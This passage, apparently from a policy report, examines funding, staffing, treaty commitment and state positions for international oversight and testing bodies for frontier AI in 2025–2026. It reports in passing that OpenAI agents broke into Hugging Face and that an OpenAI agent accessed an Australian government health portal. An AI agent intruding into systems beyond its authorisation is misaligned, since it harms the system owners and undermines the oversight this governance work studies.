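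AISI avoids these problems because a single government funds it. Its budget of roughly £66 million (nearly $90 million) comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and it can pay competitive salaries without other countries' approval. On the UN scale, Britain would contribute only about $8 million to the hypothetical $200 million agency, less than a tenth of what it spends on its own institute. Cost is therefore unlikely to be Britain's main reason for hesitating over such an agency. Britain would get a much larger programme for its money but would have to share control of it.

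Other members of the Network have far less money. Canada promised its institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, and the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. The Network has no budget of its own, so its joint work depends on what each institute can spare. Better-funded institutes can do more of the testing and probably have more influence over the methods.

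The Safety Report has the same kind of support. The interim version, which DSIT published in May 2024, gives a DSIT address for the report's secretariat (DSIT, 2024). The other governments that use the report could offer to share the cost, but no agreement obliges them to.

### Do funders wait for a mandate?

Some funding rules favour bodies with a formal legal basis. The US State Department pays international dues from an account that covers organisations the country has joined through a treaty, a convention or a specific act of Congress. An AI network founded by a joint statement would need money from elsewhere in the US budget. Aid ministries often want their payments to count as official development assistance. The OECD keeps a list of international organisations whose core funding qualifies, and a body that mainly tested frontier models would struggle to get on it, even with a multilateral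 mandate.

Legal form also matters to foundations. Under US tax rules, private foundations have fewer duties to supervise a grant if the recipient is a foreign government or an international organisation designated by the president. A new body without that status can still receive money, but the grant requires more work from the foundation's lawyers. That may be enough to make a cautious foundation choose a university instead.

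None of these rules bars all funding before states have agreed on a mandate, and some funders have not waited for one. Britain financed AISI and the Safety Report on its own authority. In October 2023 four AI companies and several philanthropic donors announced more than $10 million for the AI Safety Fund, which supports independent research. AISI launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. The project's partners included the Canadian institute, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

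The UN Panel is weak evidence that funders wait for a mandate. It had an explicit multilateral mandate from August 2025 and had named four donors by July 2026. The mandate may have persuaded them, since three are governments that support the UN, but they may equally have given because they admired Bengio or wanted influence in a new field. The claim that funders hold back until a mandate exists therefore rests on inference from budget rules and past behaviour. It is most plausible for finance ministries considering a permanent commitment and least plausible for foundations and companies supporting a project.

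An inspection agency needs roughly the same funding every year because it has to keep trained inspectors and secure computers even when no crisis is in the news. With only a two-year grant, it could hardly promise developers long-term protection for their secrets. Voluntary contributions can pay for a pilot test or a first report, but for a permanent inspectorate, states would probably have to accept an obligation to pay, and they would want to agree on its tasks first.

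## How legal basis affects staffing and expert participation

International bodies draw on part-time experts, permanent technical staff, and officials on loan from governments or other organisations. The legal form of an AI panel may matter little to a professor who gives it a few hours a week, because she keeps her university salary and pension. A full-time evaluator needs an employer that can legally sign a contract. An official on loan already has a contract with her home employer, but that employer can recall her.

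### Part-time experts

Members of the UN Panel are appointed for three years and receive no salary. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* described the seats as "non-remunerated". Unpaid service is common in UN expert groups. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, invited experts to join a working group on data governance without pay and offered to reimburse their travel only if the budget allowed it.

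Panel members are not paid for their time, though Resolution 79/325 encourages donors to pay for travel from developing countries. Most members attended two or three meetings a week, or roughly 35 to 50 between March and publication in July, not counting reading and drafting. Unpaid work is easier for a tenured professor than for a researcher who lives on consulting fees or short contracts.

A UN mandate gives experts some legal protection. Panel members should count as "experts on mission" under the UN's 1946 immunities convention, so nobody could sue them for what they say or write in that role. In 1999 the International Court of Justice upheld this immunity for Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer and UN rapporteur, after companies and others sued him for defamation over a magazine interview. Contributors to the Safety Report have no such immunity, so if an AI company sued them, they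 would have to rely on ordinary defamation law and perhaps on help from their universities or the British government.

Neither body can give its experts access to confidential systems. Even if a company or a national institute agreed to show a Panel member unpublished test results, she might need a security clearance, which only a government can grant.

### What 2,600 applications show

The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries for the Panel's 40 seats during a five-week call in September and October 2025. This is good evidence that experts will offer their time to an advisory body with a UN mandate, even without pay.

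The UN probably had fewer strong candidates to choose from than the number suggests, because applicants only had to fill in an online form and send a CV of up to three pages. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office then reviewed the candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* (2026). The US representative objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the Panel, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported.

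The applications also cannot show that these experts would have refused to serve without a mandate. The Safety Report has no multilateral mandate, yet more than 100 experts contributed to its February 2026 edition as writers, senior advisers, reviewers or government nominees. Because Bengio and the writers had the final say, a contributor could advise on a chapter without endorsing the whole report.

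Some experts have worked on both the Safety Report and the UN Panel. The first full edition of the Safety Report, published in January 2025, listed Bengio as chair, Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University as a writer, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as senior advisers. All four now sit on the UN Panel, but they did not wait for a UN mandate to work on an international assessment of AI.

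Four well-established academics may not be typical. Contributors to the Safety Report mostly joined by invitation or through governments that already took part in the AI summits, whereas anyone could apply to the Panel. The mandate may therefore have done more to widen the pool of eligible experts than to persuade reluctant ones.

The Panel also benefits from work outside the UN. According to UN Transcripts, Ressa told the General Assembly that the Panel had relied on the Safety Report's synthesis of impacts and risks. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, reports that several members of its community contributed to the Panel's preliminary report. DSIT's list of the secretariat for the interim Safety Report also includes a member from Mila alongside the British government staff. At the launch of the first full edition, the UK government promised to provide the secretariat until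 the report had a suitable long-term international home.

### Experts employed by AI companies

Judging by the United Nations' *Panel Members*, four members work mainly for large US technology companies: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. None of the four is listed as American. Another member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian state-owned bank. The list shows no member with a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

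All Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their employers. But their employers still pay them, and the public may find it hard to separate the two roles. On 21 September, Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, told reporters at a UN event that "investing in fear is not that helpful", in response to a question about former AI company employees who had warned of human extinction (The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, 2026). Ressa and Bengio also called for a more measured debate, so her view was not unusual on the Panel, but her job made it easier to dismiss as a company position.

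Because the Panel pays no salaries, it can't reasonably ask members to leave their employers for three years. A body that wanted full-time experts with no current ties to AI companies would have to employ them.

### Pay and hiring for permanent staff

An organisation with legal personality can employ its own staff. If it belongs to the UN system, it can also offer them a standard salary scale, a pension, and immunity for their official acts. Most countries exempt UN salaries from income tax. The United States taxes its own citizens, but the UN reimburses them.

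A body incorporated under national law can also employ people and has more freedom to set their pay. Its staff normally pay income tax and have no immunity unless the host country grants them privileges. A network based only on a political statement cannot employ anyone, so its evaluators remain on the payrolls of national institutes.

The table compares published salaries. UN professional posts run from P-1 to P-5, and P-4 normally requires at least seven years' experience.

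| Employer and post | Published annual pay | Date | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, P-3 | From about $70,000, plus cost-of-living supplement | 2025 scale | After UN internal tax |
| UN, P-4 | From about $85,000, plus supplement | 2025 scale | After UN internal tax |
| UN, P-5 | From about $102,000, plus supplement | 2025 scale | After UN internal tax |
| UK AI Security Institute, research staff | £65,000 to £145,000 | 2025 vacancies | Before tax |
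| Anthropic, research engineers | Mostly from above $300,000, plus shares | 2025 vacancies | Before tax |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | $555,000, plus shares | December 2025 vacancy | Before tax |

The UN adds about 70% to base pay in New York, so a new P-4 there takes home about $144,000. A researcher at the top of AISI's advertised range would take home about £89,000 (roughly $120,000) after British income tax and national insurance. New York is expensive, but UN pay is competitive with that of a well-funded national institute.

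UN pay is not competitive with pay at AI companies. The UN sets professional salaries by comparison with the best-paid national civil service, currently that of the United States. An international testing agency would need someone to do the same job as OpenAI's head of preparedness, who leads the company's work on dangerous capabilities, but even a generous reading of the UN rule would leave a large gap in pay.

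The UN's grading system also makes it hard to recruit some of the best AI evaluators, who are in their twenties and lack the experience that senior grades require. AISI can pay young researchers more by adding a large technical allowance to normal civil service pay, and an AI agency outside the UN's common pay system could do the same. The Global Fund left that system at the start of 2009, when it took over from WHO as the formal employer of its staff.

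The UN is also slow to hire. Its Secretariat has aimed to fill posts within 120 days of advertising them and has often missed that target. More recently, a cash shortage led it to freeze recruitment, and the 2026 budget abolished more than 2,000 posts. The British government staffed its AI Safety Institute much faster. The responsible department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI in June 2023, and by May 2024 the institute had about 30 technical researchers. It had no statutory basis when it hired them, but it had strong support from the prime minister and plenty of money.

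An evaluator under contract with an international body may still be barred from working with some models. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. The order would have shut out most members of an international testing team unless the team had obtained an exemption. A treaty could require governments to give accredited testers of any nationality access, but a UN resolution or a private contract with the company could not override such an order.

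### Officials on loan

Secondment lets a new body begin work before it can recruit. The UN's digital office, the ITU and UNESCO provide staff for the UN Panel's secretariat who already have contracts, pensions and immunities, and know how to organise UN meetings. But these staff may still depend on their own agencies for promotion, and these agencies compete for mandates and donor money, as Oweke notes.

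The secretariat's role is somewhat broader than the administrative and logistical help that governments originally wanted. The United Nations says that the secretariat also provides "other substantive support" when the Panel asks. Forty part-time members could hardly produce an annual report without such help. At the June briefing, Britain asked how members and non-members had shared the drafting. The Panel could reduce suspicion by publishing who drafted or edited each chapter, including people outside its membership.

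Governments can also lend their own officials, as they did for UN peacekeeping in the 1990s. Peacekeeping operations had grown quickly, and UN headquarters lacked military specialists. By the middle of the decade, more than 100 officers on loan worked there, mostly from countries that could afford to keep paying them. Developing countries objected that rich states were in effect buying posts. In 1997 the General Assembly restricted the practice to urgent needs and specialised skills the UN did not have, and the UN phased out most of the loans.

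AI evaluation would probably qualify as a specialised skill, but the same objection would apply. Britain could lend ten evaluators more easily than Kenya could lend one. If an AI body relied heavily on such loans, the countries with the largest institutes would do most of the testing and shape its methods.

An official on loan may hold a useful security clearance, but only from her own government. She also has to consider her career at home, which would put an American official in a difficult position if she found a serious flaw in an American model that the US government wanted released. UN staff may not take instructions from any government, and a founding treaty could apply the same rule to officials on loan, but it could not stop their governments from giving them worse jobs afterwards. Officials on loan are therefore better suited to developing test methods than to deciding whether a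 powerful country's model is safe.

### How nuclear and chemical inspectorates recruit

The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) employ inspectors directly. They advertise posts internationally, at salaries similar to the UN's, and usually require a technical degree and several years' experience. Both organisations train inspectors before sending them into the field.

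The IAEA's statute makes "the highest standards of efficiency, technical competence, and integrity" the main consideration in hiring. Subject to that, the agency must consider how much each member contributes and recruit as widely as possible across the world. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule but also limits professional posts, including inspector posts, to citizens of member states.

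Under the citizenship rule, an AI agency could not hire American evaluators if the United States stayed out of the treaty, or Chinese evaluators if China did. The rule gives governments an incentive to join, but until they did, the agency would lose a large part of the available talent. Its founders could allow it to hire citizens of non-member states, at least for a transitional period.

Both organisations also limit how long most professional staff can stay. The OPCW normally gives a three-year contract and limits total service to seven years. The IAEA's normal limit is also seven years, but it makes exceptions, including for inspectors. Turnover spreads posts among countries and brings in recent knowledge, but it also forces out experienced people. The OPCW's members later allowed it to rehire some former inspectors because their knowledge of chemical weapons had become hard to replace.

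A seven-year limit would do less harm in AI, where test methods can become outdated within months and few evaluators may want to stay that long. The greater worry is that a developer could hire former evaluators for what they know about the weaknesses of its competitors' unreleased models. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. An AI agency would need similar agreements and perhaps a waiting period before former staff could join a developer. But a long waiting period would discourage applicants unless the agency paid former staff during it.

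When the IAEA proposes inspectors to a state, the state can reject them or withdraw its acceptance later. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group working there, according to the agency's director general. The IAEA condemned the decision but could not send them anyway. Under a similar AI treaty, a government could reject the few evaluators who best understood its companies' models. The treaty could limit the number of refusals or require states to give reasons, although states might not accept this for inspectors from a rival country.

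### Geographic balance and scarce skills

Employing people from many countries helps an international body gain trust. A government is more likely to believe a finding if some of its own citizens had the expertise and opportunity to challenge it. Evaluators who speak different languages can also find failures that a team working in English would miss. Fairness is another argument for hiring widely. Uganda told the General Assembly in June that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI, according to UN Transcripts. Jobs at an AI agency would give some scientists from these countries experience that they could take home.

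On the other hand, few people know how to draw out a model's hidden abilities or test whether it behaves differently under observation, and many of them work in a handful of cities. If a weaker team missed a dangerous capability, every country could suffer, including those the hiring rules were meant to help. Leaving a post empty until a candidate of the right nationality applied would also be dangerous in such a fast-moving field.

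The UN Secretariat's traditional formula shows how a balance rule might work. It sets a target for the number of staff from each country, based 55% on budget contributions, 40% on membership, which counts equally for every state, and 5% on population. Under this formula and the current UN scale of contributions, an AI agency with 200 evaluators would aim for about 25 Americans, 24 Chinese and five Britons. The target for each of the smallest states would be less than half a post. The rule would probably spread jobs more widely than open competition, but it would still favour the largest contributors.

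Nationality is also a poor guide to where someone acquired their skills. Only two UN Panel members sit as US nationals, but at least eight hold posts at American universities, according to the UN's short biographies, including scientists from Iran, Senegal, Latvia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. An AI agency could likewise hire an Indian or Nigerian evaluator from a laboratory in California. This reduces the conflict between balancing nationalities and hiring for skill, but it does little for universities in India or Nigeria.

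The IAEA statute's order of priorities seems right for AI evaluators too. Candidates should first meet a demanding technical standard, and the agency should then seek geographical balance among those who pass. To avoid favouring the same few countries indefinitely, it would also have to train people. The IAEA runs a traineeship in nuclear safeguards, lasting most of a year, for young graduates from developing countries, and some later become inspectors. An AI agency could start a similar programme, funded by voluntary contributions, before it had any right to inspect.

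## How states commit to a body, and where they stand on AI

An AI agency could send inspectors only to countries that had agreed to admit them. Governments usually reach such an agreement in stages over several years, and many stop partway. In 2026 dozens of governments called for more international control of AI, but none of those outside the EU accepted a duty to show an unreleased model to an international body.

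### The steps of commitment

| Step | What the state takes on | How it can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a statement | A public expectation that it will act accordingly | By changing its policy |
| Voting for a resolution | A public position, and a share of any cost that the organisation's budget covers | By voting differently next time, though the costs remain |
| Signing a treaty | A duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose | By declaring that it will not ratify |
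| Ratifying a treaty | All the treaty's duties, once the treaty is in force | By withdrawing, usually after a notice period |
| Paying dues | An annual bill | By withdrawing, though it still owes its arrears |
| Admitting inspectors | Foreign officials on its territory, and laws that make companies cooperate | By withdrawing, or in practice by obstructing them |

A head of government can endorse a statement quickly, without asking parliament or changing a law. A General Assembly vote takes more diplomatic work because governments bargain over the text and then have to defend their votes in public.

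A state can easily end the duty that comes with signing a treaty. The United States signed the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court in December 2000. In May 2002 the next administration told the UN that the United States did not intend to ratify the treaty and no longer had any obligations from its signature.

Ratification is harder, especially in the United States, where two-thirds of the senators present must consent to a treaty. Presidents have nonetheless withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. To ratify an AI treaty with inspections, a government would also have to pass the necessary domestic law over companies' objections before it saw any benefit.

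Even then, the treaty binds nobody until it meets the conditions its drafters set for entry into force. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states. The United States and China signed but never ratified, so thirty years later it is still not in force. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons needed ratification by any 50 states. It entered into force in January 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. The drafters of an AI treaty would face the same choice. Requiring American and Chinese ratification would let either government block the treaty, but without that requirement it might take effect without covering the companies that matter most.

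Inspections do not always begin soon after a state ratifies a treaty. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, which obliged it to conclude an inspection agreement with the IAEA within 18 months, but it did not conclude one until 1992. A six-year delay in inspecting AI would span several generations of models.

States also leave treaties when their circumstances change. Because of the threat from Russia, Finland gave notice in July 2025 that it was withdrawing from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and its withdrawal took effect six months later. Estonia and Latvia left at about the same time. All three had complied with this binding treaty for years. A government that thought an AI treaty was holding it back against a rival might also decide to leave.

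### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention has been signed but is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and in September 2026 it had only the EU's. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three. The EU also handled the convention on behalf of its member states, which did not sign separately, so the three will probably have to come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, which include Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

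The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which begins when the last required ratification arrives. If that ratification arrived on 10 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May. Each party would then have two years to submit its first report on how it was applying the convention, so the first reports might not appear until spring 2029. A party can leave after a similar three-month period.

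The convention would have little effect on frontier models before their release. It generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each party can choose to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or to take other appropriate measures.

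The convention's Conference of the Parties could propose amendments and help parties settle disputes amicably, but it could not inspect a company or examine a model, because the convention leaves supervision to the parties' own authorities. These limits are reasonable for a treaty about human rights and democracy that was never meant to create an inspectorate. They should also have made the convention easier to ratify, but ratification has been slow. This suggests that light duties alone do not lead governments to ratify quickly, perhaps because they also gain little by joining early.

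### The Call for Control

The Call for Control that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026 is at the first step, endorsement. Its strongest demand is that companies accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. Only governments can make testing mandatory, but the signatories do not promise to pass such laws. They call on governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in all regions access to trusted evaluation.

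The passage on a new institution is more cautious. It asks UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating" an institution, but names no forum for the talks and sets no deadline. The institution should be able to "enable verification", which could mean either sending inspectors or accrediting national institutes to do the verification. Some news reports make the text sound stronger than it is. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes it as a call for binding international oversight, but the text does not contain the word "binding".

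At the launch, the President of Finland published a list of 22 signatories, who represented 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. The statement remained open to other leaders, but Biometric Update still reported 22 signatories in an article written after 23 November.

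The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, as the Hindustan Times pointed out, so any report that counts France among the original signatories is mistaken. Of the ten members of the Network, which links the government testing institutes, only Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore are represented. The five missing members include the United States and Britain, which have two of the most experienced institutes, and an institution that "builds on existing mechanisms" would need both.

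Kazakhstan's president signed the Call two months after his country joined the founding agreement of WAICO, the organisation sponsored by China. He evidently saw no conflict between the two, and there is little room for one at this stage because the Call creates no membership, dues or duties.

### The Security Council meeting

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France, which held the presidency that month, convened the meeting and argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain expertise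 in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons.

The United States rejected international control at the meeting. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). He saw no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures, and told the other governments to regulate on behalf of their own people, as the United States would for Americans.

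Kratsios had taken the same position at a Council meeting a year earlier, when he rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, had evidently not changed this US position. But the United States does accept some cooperation. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Kratsios was willing to share best practices, and the US institute remains a member of the Network.

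China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. He directed most of his criticism at American technology policy, though he did not name the United States. According to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, he accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological lead and of pressing other countries to choose their technology over China's. He also said large technology companies should submit to regulation by law and public oversight. China could support all of these measures without letting foreign evaluators into its laboratories.

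Britain and France supported international action at the meeting. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies and that AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate AI. Both countries were promoting their own initiatives that autumn, which may explain why neither had signed the Call for Control two days earlier.

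### What the companies asked for

The heads of the two leading American developers asked the Council for more international cooperation than their government wanted. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast and accurate systems for reporting AI incidents, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn each other of vulnerabilities.

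According to Xinhua, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, and global standards for testing models, together with a duty to notify others of incidents that matter for global security.

The ban would be the easiest of these for states to accept, but it would add little to existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already prohibits its parties from developing such weapons by any method. It has no inspectors, and negotiations to add a verification system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The verification Amodei requests would fill a much larger gap and demand much more from states.

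Incident reporting has the widest support. At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, and the Call for Control also proposes shared reports. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, went further and suggested making companies share full records of their agents' actions. Countries without frontier developers have an interest in such a system. On the day of the meeting, the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics portal. A later government review found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update.

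A reporting duty would still require domestic laws, since companies usually learn of an incident first. Governments would also have to agree on what to report, and an intelligence agency might prefer to keep a newly discovered vulnerability secret. Solving these problems seems easier than agreeing on the terms of inspections, so reporting is a plausible first duty for a new body.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

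The day after the Council meeting, President Trump hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, at the White House. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold what the US government calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

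The Center on International Cooperation describes the agreement on incidents as narrow. The agreement creates no institution and gives other countries no right to information, but it includes the two governments whose cooperation any global body would need most. Such arrangements have useful precedents. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships, and their navies reviewed the agreement every year without an international secretariat.

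The agreement is also consistent with US opposition to global governance, because it makes the United States answerable only to China, and the United States could end it without a vote by other countries. These same features make it a poor substitute for a multilateral mandate. However, if officials from both countries learn to describe incidents in the same terms, a wider reporting system could later use those terms.

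### Singapore's framework convention and China's organisation

On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that countries "must explore all options", including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. This was more tentative than the headline of Garekar's article, in which Singapore "proposes" a convention. Balakrishnan added that states might need an institution for common technical standards, and cited the ITU and the IAEA as examples. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye also called for a common legal framework in his speech.

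Balakrishnan thought it was too late to stop development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. He wanted rigorous testing before release, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. As a first step, he suggested scientific cooperation on comparable tests and the reporting of incidents across borders. He acknowledged that countries do not trust each other.

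A framework convention would suit this lack of trust because states could join it before they agreed on detailed duties. The UN's climate convention opened for signature in 1992 and entered into force less than two years later. The United States ratified it but never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which would have set binding limits on its emissions. An AI convention could likewise attract many members but leave the difficult duties to a protocol that the most important states never join.

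Parliamentarians for Global Action, a cross-party network of legislators, wants the General Assembly to adopt a resolution that starts negotiations on Singapore's idea. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration, according to Biometric Update. Their signatures do not commit their governments, but many of the legislators would have a vote if a treaty came up for ratification.

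China has formally gone further than Singapore, since WAICO already has a founding agreement with 29 signatories. Opening China's annual AI conference in Shanghai in July, Xi promised to expand cooperation with regional organisations in Asia, Africa, the Arab world and Latin America. He also objected to countries "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI, a long-standing Chinese complaint (Fortune, 2026). His argument would appeal to governments that want access to AI technology. It is harder to reconcile with strict controls on dangerous models, because governments would probably justify many such controls on security grounds.

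The 29 signatories have taken a more formal step than the leaders who endorsed the Call for Control, but they have not necessarily accepted stricter duties on frontier AI. A treaty organisation can concentrate on training and technology transfer, while a group with no treaty can ask for inspections.

### The November vote on the Russian draft

In late November the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, voted on a Russian draft resolution about the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. According to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), the draft's title refers to supporting the work of the two bodies, and its 13 points include the UN's central role in global discussions of AI. The draft covers only non-military uses. This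 suits Russia, whose UN ambassador has said he sees no reason for further restrictions on military AI.

The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among those in favour, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). Russian media reported 42 abstentions, but EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release, gives 47. The higher figure would mean that 183 states took part, close to the totals for two other drafts approved at the same meeting. However, EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions on one of those drafts, about trade, so it may have repeated the number by mistake. Abstentions do not count as votes, so the result is the same either way.

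EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reported the result shortly before midnight in New York on 24 November. Russia's UN mission also dates the vote to 24 November.

The governments that objected had different reasons:

| State or group | Explanation reported by EconoTimes |
|---|---|
| United States | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
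| EU, represented by Ireland | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before talks on substance |
| United Kingdom | The vote showed that the text lacked consensus |
| Canada, also for Australia and New Zealand | The objections were mainly procedural |

None of these objections is to the Panel itself, although the United States had voted against appointing its members in February. The EU's objection probably concerns the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, in which the Assembly may decide the Panel's future. A resolution adopted a year earlier could give its sponsors an advantage in that negotiation.

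Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the result differently, saying that Western states were trying to delay important decisions and that the supporters wanted a digital future without diktats from certain countries and corporations, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*. Some supporters were more reserved. Mexico voted in favour but called on others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies.

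Zambia explained its abstention by pointing out that developing countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue. The resolution supports the Dialogue in general terms but does not pay for a Zambian delegation to attend.

The General Assembly's plenary is due to consider the draft in December. It normally confirms the committee's decisions, because all 193 member states sit in both, though the vote count can change. On 15 December the Assembly is also due to hold an informal plenary on responsible AI to build political support for the May 2027 Dialogue. Informal meetings do not adopt resolutions, so this one cannot open treaty negotiations or give a new body a mandate.

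### Support without duties

The signatories of the Call for Control cannot ratify an institution that nobody has drafted, so the lack of ratifications does not prove they are insincere. A better test is whether they have taken steps already open to them, such as ratifying the Council of Europe's convention. Norway, which launched the Call, signed the convention on the first day but had not ratified it by September. Neither had Iceland or Moldova, which also signed on the first day and later endorsed the Call. The convention would not control frontier AI, but its duties are light, and a government that is slow to accept them may be even slower to accept inspections.

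Every signatory could also pass a domestic law requiring independent testing of models sold in its market, without waiting for a treaty. The EU comes closest with its AI Act. A small country would find this harder to do alone, since a developer could leave its market. This gives such a country good reason to want an international institution, but also gives others reason to doubt how much its commitment would achieve without the larger markets.

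Most of the signatories have few or no frontier developers, so the heaviest duties under a future treaty would fall on the United States and China. Supporting inspections is much easier for a government when the inspectors will mainly visit other countries. Its support may be sincere, since a dangerous model would harm its country too, but it cannot provide the access the institution would need.

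Declarations have sometimes led quickly to treaties. At the end of an October 1996 conference of about 50 governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines, Canada invited them back to sign a treaty the following year. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The Call for Control is backed by a similar group of middle-sized powers, but it lacks a deadline and a date for negotiations. Countries that joined the mine ban could reduce the danger without the largest powers by destroying their own mines, whereas most of the Call's signatories have no frontier models to put under control.

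## Proposed bodies that advise, set standards or pool research

The leaders who signed the Call for Control left the design of a new institution open, but researchers have been proposing designs for more than a decade. In their 2023 literature review, *International AI Institutions*, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos examined 49 proposals for new AI bodies and concluded that most were vague about the features a body would need to do its job.

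### Two ways to classify the proposals

Maas and Villalobos sort the proposals into seven models by purpose. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight tasks that may need international action, from safety research to controls on computing power, and groups them into four idealised institutions. Its co-authors included Bengio and employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The paper leaves open whether new or existing organisations should take on the tasks.

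The table matches the two lists and adds the least formal legal basis each kind of body could start with. Its examples include the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering, the particle physics laboratory CERN, and Gavi, which finances vaccines for poor countries.

| Model (Maas and Villalobos) | Closest institution (Ho and colleagues) | Example | Least legal basis | Who would be bound |
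|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC | One government's commission | No one |
| Political consensus and norms | No separate body | G20 | Joint statement | No one |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization | ICAO, FATF | Joint statement, plus national laws | Companies, under national laws |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | The same organisation, if it monitors compliance | IAEA | Treaty for inspections; national laws for export controls | Member states, and companies through national laws |
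| Stabilisation and emergency response | No separate body | Financial Stability Board | Joint statement | No one, unless states accept a duty to report |
| Joint research | AI Safety Project | CERN | Contract between the partners | The partners |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, Global Fund | Incorporation under national law | Donors and recipients, under contracts |

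A more formal basis is sometimes better. European governments signed a treaty in 1953 to found CERN, and a treaty suited a laboratory that would need their money for decades.

Ho and colleagues put standards and monitoring in one organisation, while Maas and Villalobos separate coordination from enforcement. This separation is useful to lawyers because experts can publish a standard without anyone's consent, but international inspectors need the consent of the state they visit.

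Ho and colleagues also don't treat emergency response separately. Maas and Villalobos suggest the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents as a promising model. States adopted it five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it requires them to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders. A similar treaty could cover incidents like the breach of Hugging Face. A warning could give other countries time to protect hospitals or power grids, even if it came too late to stop an AI system already in use.

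### Scientific assessment

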